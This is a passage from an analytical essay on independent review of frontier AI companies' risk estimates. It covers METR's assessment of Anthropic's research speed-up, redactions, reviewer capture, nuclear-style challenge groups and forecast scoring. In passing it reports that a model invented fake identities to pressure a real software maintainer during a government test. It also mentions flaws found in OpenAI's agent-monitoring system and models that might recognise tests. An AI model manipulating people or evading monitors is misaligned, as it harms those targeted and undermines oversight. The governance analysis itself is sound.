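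Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Estimate from benchmark scores | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
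| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main figure when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts only for error in each model's score. The choice of method matters more, and most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

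METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. Whether that crosses a threshold set at a doubling depends on whether the other 20% counts toward the threshold and which earlier period is used as the baseline. Reviewers with no stake in Anthropic could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the threshold was crossed.

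Anthropic did not dispute the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, answered questions about the redactions in a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British House of Commons, and wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026).

### What the redactions removed

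Readers of METR's assessment can check the benchmark analysis, but Anthropic removed most of the other evidence, which METR found more informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

Earlier redactions had done much less damage. In 2025 Anthropic removed some technical details from the pilot sabotage report and asked METR to judge its choices publicly. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and openness, but asked for a summary of one important omission about how Anthropic had ruled out a large jump in ability between models. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had shared a relevant estimate with METR. It kept the estimate itself secret, which METR thought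 appropriate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them, drawing on private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a repost of METR's summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

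Much of the difference is probably due to subject matter. Evidence about how a company makes faster progress is more useful to its competitors than evidence about a misbehaving agent usually is. If so, the public will be least able to check companies' estimates about automated research, where those estimates may become most important.

Redaction also prevents a second reviewer from checking the first one's work. The Commons committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic could let a government institute repeat the analysis in confidence, which would give outsiders a second opinion without revealing the company's secrets to competitors.

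It is unclear which answer the redactions favour. The assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when evidence of very fast progress might have attracted investors as well as alarmed regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published part does. That may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can confirm it.

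When readers can't see the evidence, they have to ask how far they can trust the reviewer. Bot Mutiny lists three disclosures by METR that bear on this:

- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.
- METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.
- Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

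Many heads of internal audit have said they were told to stay out of a high-risk area, and the dropped check resembles those cases. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason. But a reviewer with the right to publish still lacks full control over its findings if the client can cancel part of the work.

### When outsiders were more reassuring

METR's staff had not expected to find AI speeding up research much, according to Mowshowitz, who found their low expectations surprising. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In September, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Some well-informed outsiders thus had a more reassuring view of the speed-up than the company did, and METR moved towards the company's view after seeing its data.

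This counts against the idea that independent reviewers are simply more pessimistic. It also fits the earlier prediction that reviewers with little access will err in both directions. Outsiders could not judge Anthropic's capabilities well from its public models, because the company had stronger models that it used only internally.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up experiments much more quickly and still wait just as long for a training run, so personal speed is weak evidence of how fast the company's models improve.

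### Reviews before release, and outside tests

Nearly all these reviews appeared months after the models they concerned. On the day Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, however, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research. METR worked without pay and had access to the model for 10 business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. The review that appeared soonest after a release was therefore also one of the least independent. The most independent reviews came too late to affect the releases.

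Outsiders have also tested models and safeguards directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

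Neither exercise produced a risk estimate to compare with a company's. But both produced evidence that an author would have to address in the next safety case, and a reviewer who only reads what the company has written cannot produce such evidence. OpenAI's new embedded assessors may produce more of it.

### How far the reviews can settle the question

| Review | Did the reviewer accept the conclusion on risk? | Main objection |
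|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Yes | Overconfidence about hidden reasoning and tests |
| METR, March 2026 | Yes | The model might recognise tests |
| DeepMind reviewers, April 2026 | They judged the argument inadequate and made no estimate of their own | Undefined terms, unclear scope and weak evidence |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes, but only because of other evidence | The report did not support its conclusion |
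| METR, November 2026 | Yes | The models might already have crossed a threshold |

If the companies' stakes badly distorted their estimates, a reviewer without those stakes would probably reject some of the conclusions. METR has not rejected a conclusion in any of its four reviews in the table. The simplest explanation is that the risk from these models was low, so even a biased author would have reached the right answer. In the earlier model of a biased author, bias changed the decision only when the risk was near the threshold. The November review covered the closest call of the four, and was the one where the reviewer disagreed with the public report about a threshold.

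METR's agreement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had not chosen METR. A company can pick a reviewer whose views it already knows, and the two organisations' staff share training, friends and many assumptions about which risks matter. Any bias they share would not show up as disagreement. The published reviews may also be a skewed sample, because Anthropic could veto the publication of some reviews.

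The only reviewers in the table whom the company apparently did not choose were also the most critical. They also had the least access and applied the strictest standard, so their independence may have had little to do with their criticism. To separate these causes, a company would have to give the same evidence and instructions to two teams, one that it chose and one chosen by someone else.

Four of the five reviews come from one evaluator examining one company, so they are closer to a single case followed over a year than to a sample. No outcome has yet shown whose estimate was better. The dispute over research speed may be the first where one does, because later models will show whether progress doubled in 2026. Anthropic's August figure and METR's November figure can then both be checked against the result.

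## Differences between these professions and AI safety cases

Later models may settle the dispute over research speed, but they will probably never show whose estimate of catastrophic risk was better. In this respect, AI differs from most professions where researchers have tested independent review.

### Few outcomes to learn from

Amoco drilled at least 28 prospects a year and soon knew how far its forecasts were off. An AI company could release models for years without a catastrophe whether its risk estimates were good or bad. Suppose it estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1% per release when the true risk is 3%. The chance of fifty releases without a catastrophe would be 22%, compared with 61% if the estimate were right, so such a record would favour the company's figure by less than three to one. Both of these risks are enormous, and smaller ones would be even harder to tell apart.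 If the company's figure were 0.01% and the true risk 0.1%, the two chances would be 95% and 99.5%, and the record would provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

Without the kind of feedback that drilling provides, a biased author never learns of the error, and a lenient reviewer's reputation never suffers. This strengthens the case for removing any stake in the result beforehand, because nothing will correct the error later. The lack of feedback also makes the benefit harder to prove. Back-checks could confirm the improvement in Gujarat, but an AI company that set up an independent team would see its risk estimates rise or fall without knowing whether they had become more accurate.

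### Who pays for optimism

If an oil company believes an exaggerated forecast, it loses its own money on the disappointing well, so even an assurance team that reports to the head of exploration can be useful. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, however, would fall on people outside the AI company.

Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $500 million and the release looks profitable. The expected harm to everyone is $5 billion. The company would gain from the release even if its risk estimate were perfect.

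This strengthens the case for separating reviewers from the whole company, since its executives and shareholders gain from a low estimate as much as the launch team does. It also limits what any reviewer can achieve, because someone must have a reason to act on an accurate estimate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest using liability laws to make developers pay for the harm they cause, and charging lower insurance premiums to companies that get credible outside assessments. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want accurate reviewers. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns either, and Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI is hard to insure because its risks could be global. Insurance is therefore more promising for moderate harms than for catastrophes.

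### Unsettled methods

Shell's reserves had to meet the SEC's rules, and S&P's criteria required a cushion of 0.75%. Reviewers of AI risk rarely have rules like these to apply. The field lacks technical standards, so evaluators structure their work in different ways and their results are hard to compare, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

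When methods are loose, motivated optimism can affect an estimate more, as the forensic experts' scores suggested. This is another reason for independent review, but independent reviewers have no settled method either, so a company can dismiss an unwelcome finding as a difference of opinion. A company also gains more from shopping for a favorable reviewer when estimates are noisy, so the power to choose the reviewer may matter even more in AI than in credit rating.

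AI assessments also go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. They expect audits of a model's abilities to lose their value fastest, and audits of how the company makes decisions to last longest. The speed of change favours a permanent team, inside or outside the company, over occasional visits by outsiders.

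### Independent challenge in British nuclear power

Nuclear operators also have very few disasters to learn from, and much of the harm from one would fall on other people. Their methods are far more mature than those used for AI, but the way they divide the work is a useful model. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out what its inspectors should look for.

Under ONR's *Safety cases*, the operator owns the safety case because it has the legal duty to keep the plant safe. The people who use the case should help prepare it. The operator should write it so that others can review it independently, and should identify where the case is optimistic or uncertain without accumulating excessive pessimism.

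ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) describes a separate group that questions the operator's decisions. Its members must not manage the activity under review, have a vested interest in it or have helped develop the proposal. ONR distinguishes this work from advice and thinks the two may need separate teams. The experiment on Australian internal auditors supports that distinction.

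The group reports to the most senior nuclear safety director and has access to the board through that person. It may look into any area, and it can advise managers to halt an activity. ONR suggests that managers who reject a formal letter of concern should have to record their reasons. Inspectors also look for arrangements that require the group's agreement before major steps, such as starting up a new plant. Separately, the site licence requires a nuclear safety committee, which can't meet without at least one member who is independent of the operator.

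At Anthropic, by contrast, colleagues comment on a draft Risk Report, but their agreement is not required. However, the nuclear reviewers are usually the operator's employees, and ONR's guide has no specific rule on their bonuses or shares.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, calls the sector's safety record excellent. It's unclear from the record how much internal challenge contributed, because operators also face a strict regulator. Fingleton found wasteful duplication in the defence sector, where the second and third lines both re-examined technical detail the first had already covered. He wants the first line to do most of the technical review, and the second to check the process and examine only high-risk areas in depth. The prime minister accepted all the review's recommendations, according to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review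 Comment* (2025).

Auditors who check only the process can miss a flawed argument, as Haddon-Cave warned. An AI company that followed Fingleton's advice would need to treat every model near a danger threshold as high-risk and have the reviewer produce a second risk estimate for each one.

### Proposals for AI companies

Schuett wants AI developers to set up an internal audit department. Its staff could attend discussions of test results, challenge biased interpretations, and tell the board how far to trust the executives' risk reports. Employees could also bring concerns to the department in confidence.

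Gomez and colleagues compare ways to staff such a department. An in-house team keeps secrets safest, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Hiring an outside firm to do all the work looks more independent, but exposes more secrets to people who know less about the company's systems. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, so that the most sensitive material can stay with insiders.

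*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that internal audit is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. It proposes private auditors who examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches current best practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper leaves open who should pay, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal, just as the oil consultants who recommend assurance gain work from their recommendations.

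Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a common fund, to which each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. The fund would also choose the assessors and rotate them between companies, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors and paid them from a pool. Even $10 million could employ 20 reviewers for a year at $500,000 each, whereas METR's study of research speed took about half a person-year.

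An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money and bring the founding members together. The companies under review could therefore influence who runs the fund and which assessors qualify.

| Feature | Internal audit department | Nuclear-style challenge group | Outside auditors | Common fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reviewer | The company | The company | Undecided, but pay may not depend on findings | The fund, mainly from developers' contributions |
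| Whom the reviewer reports to | The board | The senior safety director, with access to the board | Their own firm, under an oversight body | Their own organisation |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The board appoints the head | The company | Undecided | The fund |
| Where the reviewer's career leads | Cooling-off period for staff from technical teams | No rule on later jobs | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Rotation between companies |
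| Whose number is used | The company's | The company's, but major steps need the group's agreement | The company's, alongside the auditor's findings | Not specified |
| Who may publish | The company | Not specified | Auditor and company, with redactions | Not specified |
| Access | Unrestricted in principle | No area off limits | Deep, through secure channels | "Sufficient", through secure channels |
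| Cost | Salaries, and possible delays | Salaries, and some duplicated work | Rises with the level of assurance | About $10–50 million per leading company |

A company could combine these proposals. The common fund mainly determines who chooses and pays the reviewer, while the nuclear arrangement gives reviewers the most influence over a decision before it takes effect. An outside auditor paid by the fund could also rely on records that an internal team had kept from the start of a project.

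### Knowledge, delay and security

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment can't replace internal work, because a company's own teams know its systems better. METR's staff, for example, underestimated how much AI was speeding up research until they saw Anthropic's data. This is a reason to give reviewers better access or to place an independent team inside the company, but not to leave the authors unchecked. The forum also reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, including mistakes in how the developer ran them. Because repeating every test would be expensive, the forum suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a threshold.

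Review can also delay a release. Schuett expects that if an internal audit department found flaws in a risk assessment, the release could be delayed by weeks or months. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between major models. A permanent team could do much of the review while the company was still developing the model, and reserve full re-estimates for models near a threshold.

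Schuett adds that a delay may benefit the company, and gives the example of Alphabet, whose shares fell by 9% after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because a reviewer of catastrophic risk would not have been looking for such mistakes. Review causes some delay, and whether that delay is justified depends on how dangerous the model might be.

Every additional person with access to a model's inner workings could leak or steal them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a practice used in company mergers, where a small "clean team" sees confidential information but stays out of decisions where taking part would create a conflict. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, using its devices. Software that would protect both sides' secrets during a test is less advanced, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems.

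Companies can also use security as an excuse to withhold access. The paper therefore recommends that AI auditors follow financial auditors in drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

### Effects on authors and reviewers

Authors may take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose an author working alone finds 80% of the flaws in a safety case, and a reviewer finds half of those that remain. Together they find 90%. If the author takes less care because of the review and finds only 60%, the total falls to 80%, the same as without a review. If the author finds less than 60%, more flaws are missed than if there had been no review.

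To address this, ONR says reviewers must not take over line managers' primary responsibility for safety. A company could reinforce this by recording how many flaws the reviewer found in each author's work and using that record in promotion decisions. Checking may make authors more careful, as it perhaps did in Gujarat, but that probably depends on whether they face consequences when a reviewer finds a mistake.

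Reviewers can also become too close to the company, which is why Schuett wants outside reviewers as well as an internal audit department. But outsiders depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, and may depend on its money. In other fields, auditors' independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit. Paying assessors from a common fund would end their financial dependence on any one developer but make them dependent on the fund.

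Companies can look for signs of capture before a failure. In internal surveys at Boeing, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An AI company could ask its reviewers the same questions in an anonymous survey and send the answers directly to the board.

Finding reviewers without a stake is difficult too. In January 2026, perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time at outside organisations that evaluate the safety of leading AI models, and many experts own shares in the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. It would also let recent employees work on narrow technical questions. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could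 end up leading in name only while a subcontractor did the real work. Disclosure is also a weak safeguard, as the jar-of-coins experiment showed.

The company could pay internal reviewers in cash instead of shares. OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in shares in 2025. At that rate, replacing the shares of ten reviewers would cost about $15 million a year. The company would save a similar amount in shares, so the main obstacle may be that reviewers would miss out on any rise in the share price. Shares they already own would remain a problem until they sold them.

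Reviewers may also be too cautious. Fingleton argues that the nuclear system punishes failure but can't reward success, which leads to decisions out of proportion to the risk. Such decisions can also deprive the public of benefits. By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but regulators can't take this into account in individual decisions. An AI reviewer could similarly expect blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful release. However, Fingleton was asked to find ways to build faster and more cheaply, and his review doesn't cite its consultation responses directly, so readers can't check how common excessive caution is.

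One remedy is to keep the estimate separate from the safety margin. Fingleton wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. An AI company's board could set a stricter threshold if it wanted more protection, while the reviewer reported an honest estimate. A reviewer who secretly adds a margin makes the estimate less accurate and hides the choice of margin from the people responsible for it.

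### Scoring near-term forecasts

Companies can also discourage both caution and optimism by asking reviewers for predictions that can be checked within months. Schuett suggests that internal auditors use early test results to predict later ones, which would show decision-makers how far to trust the tests. The author and the reviewer could each make such predictions for the next model, and someone else could compare them with the results.

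The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the next model has a 30% chance of passing a test of a dangerous skill. An author who says 10% will score 0.25 on average, and an overcautious reviewer who says 40% will score 0.22. Someone who says 30% will score 0.21, the lowest possible average. Unlike Amoco's bonus, which staff could have earned by widening their ranges, this score gives forecasters no reason to report anything but their real belief.

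The differences are small, so it would take about 80 unrelated questions like this one before the gap between the author and the honest forecaster could be expected to stand out from chance. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1, but these results are related because a stronger model tends to do better on all of them. If they had a correlation of just 0.1, all 212 would provide only as much information as about ten unrelated questions. The company would then need eight or nine models to reach the equivalent of 80, which would take about two and a half years at one model every 110 days.

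Companies would also have to prevent cheating. Authors may already have seen early results, and a launch team can train a model to do better or worse on a particular test. The forecasts should therefore be recorded before anyone tests the model, and someone outside both teams should choose the questions and run the tests.

A good score would not prove that a reviewer can estimate catastrophic risk. Predicting a benchmark result requires knowledge of the model, but estimating the risk of a catastrophe also requires judgements about attackers, safeguards and events that have never happened. Reviewers could forecast questions closer to catastrophic risk, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a week, or how many serious near misses the company will record in the next six months. METR's risk analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already includes a forecast of OpenAI's future models,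 based partly on what OpenAI privately told METR about its plans. That forecast can be checked against later models.

Near-term forecasts could also help measure motivated optimism inside an AI company. Safety case authors could forecast the results of two sets of tests that are equally hard to predict, one that will affect whether the company can release a model and one that won't. Ignorance and ordinary overconfidence should affect both sets of forecasts about equally. If the authors underestimated dangerous abilities mainly when a release depended on the results, and reviewers with no stake in the release did not, the authors' stake would be the most likely cause.
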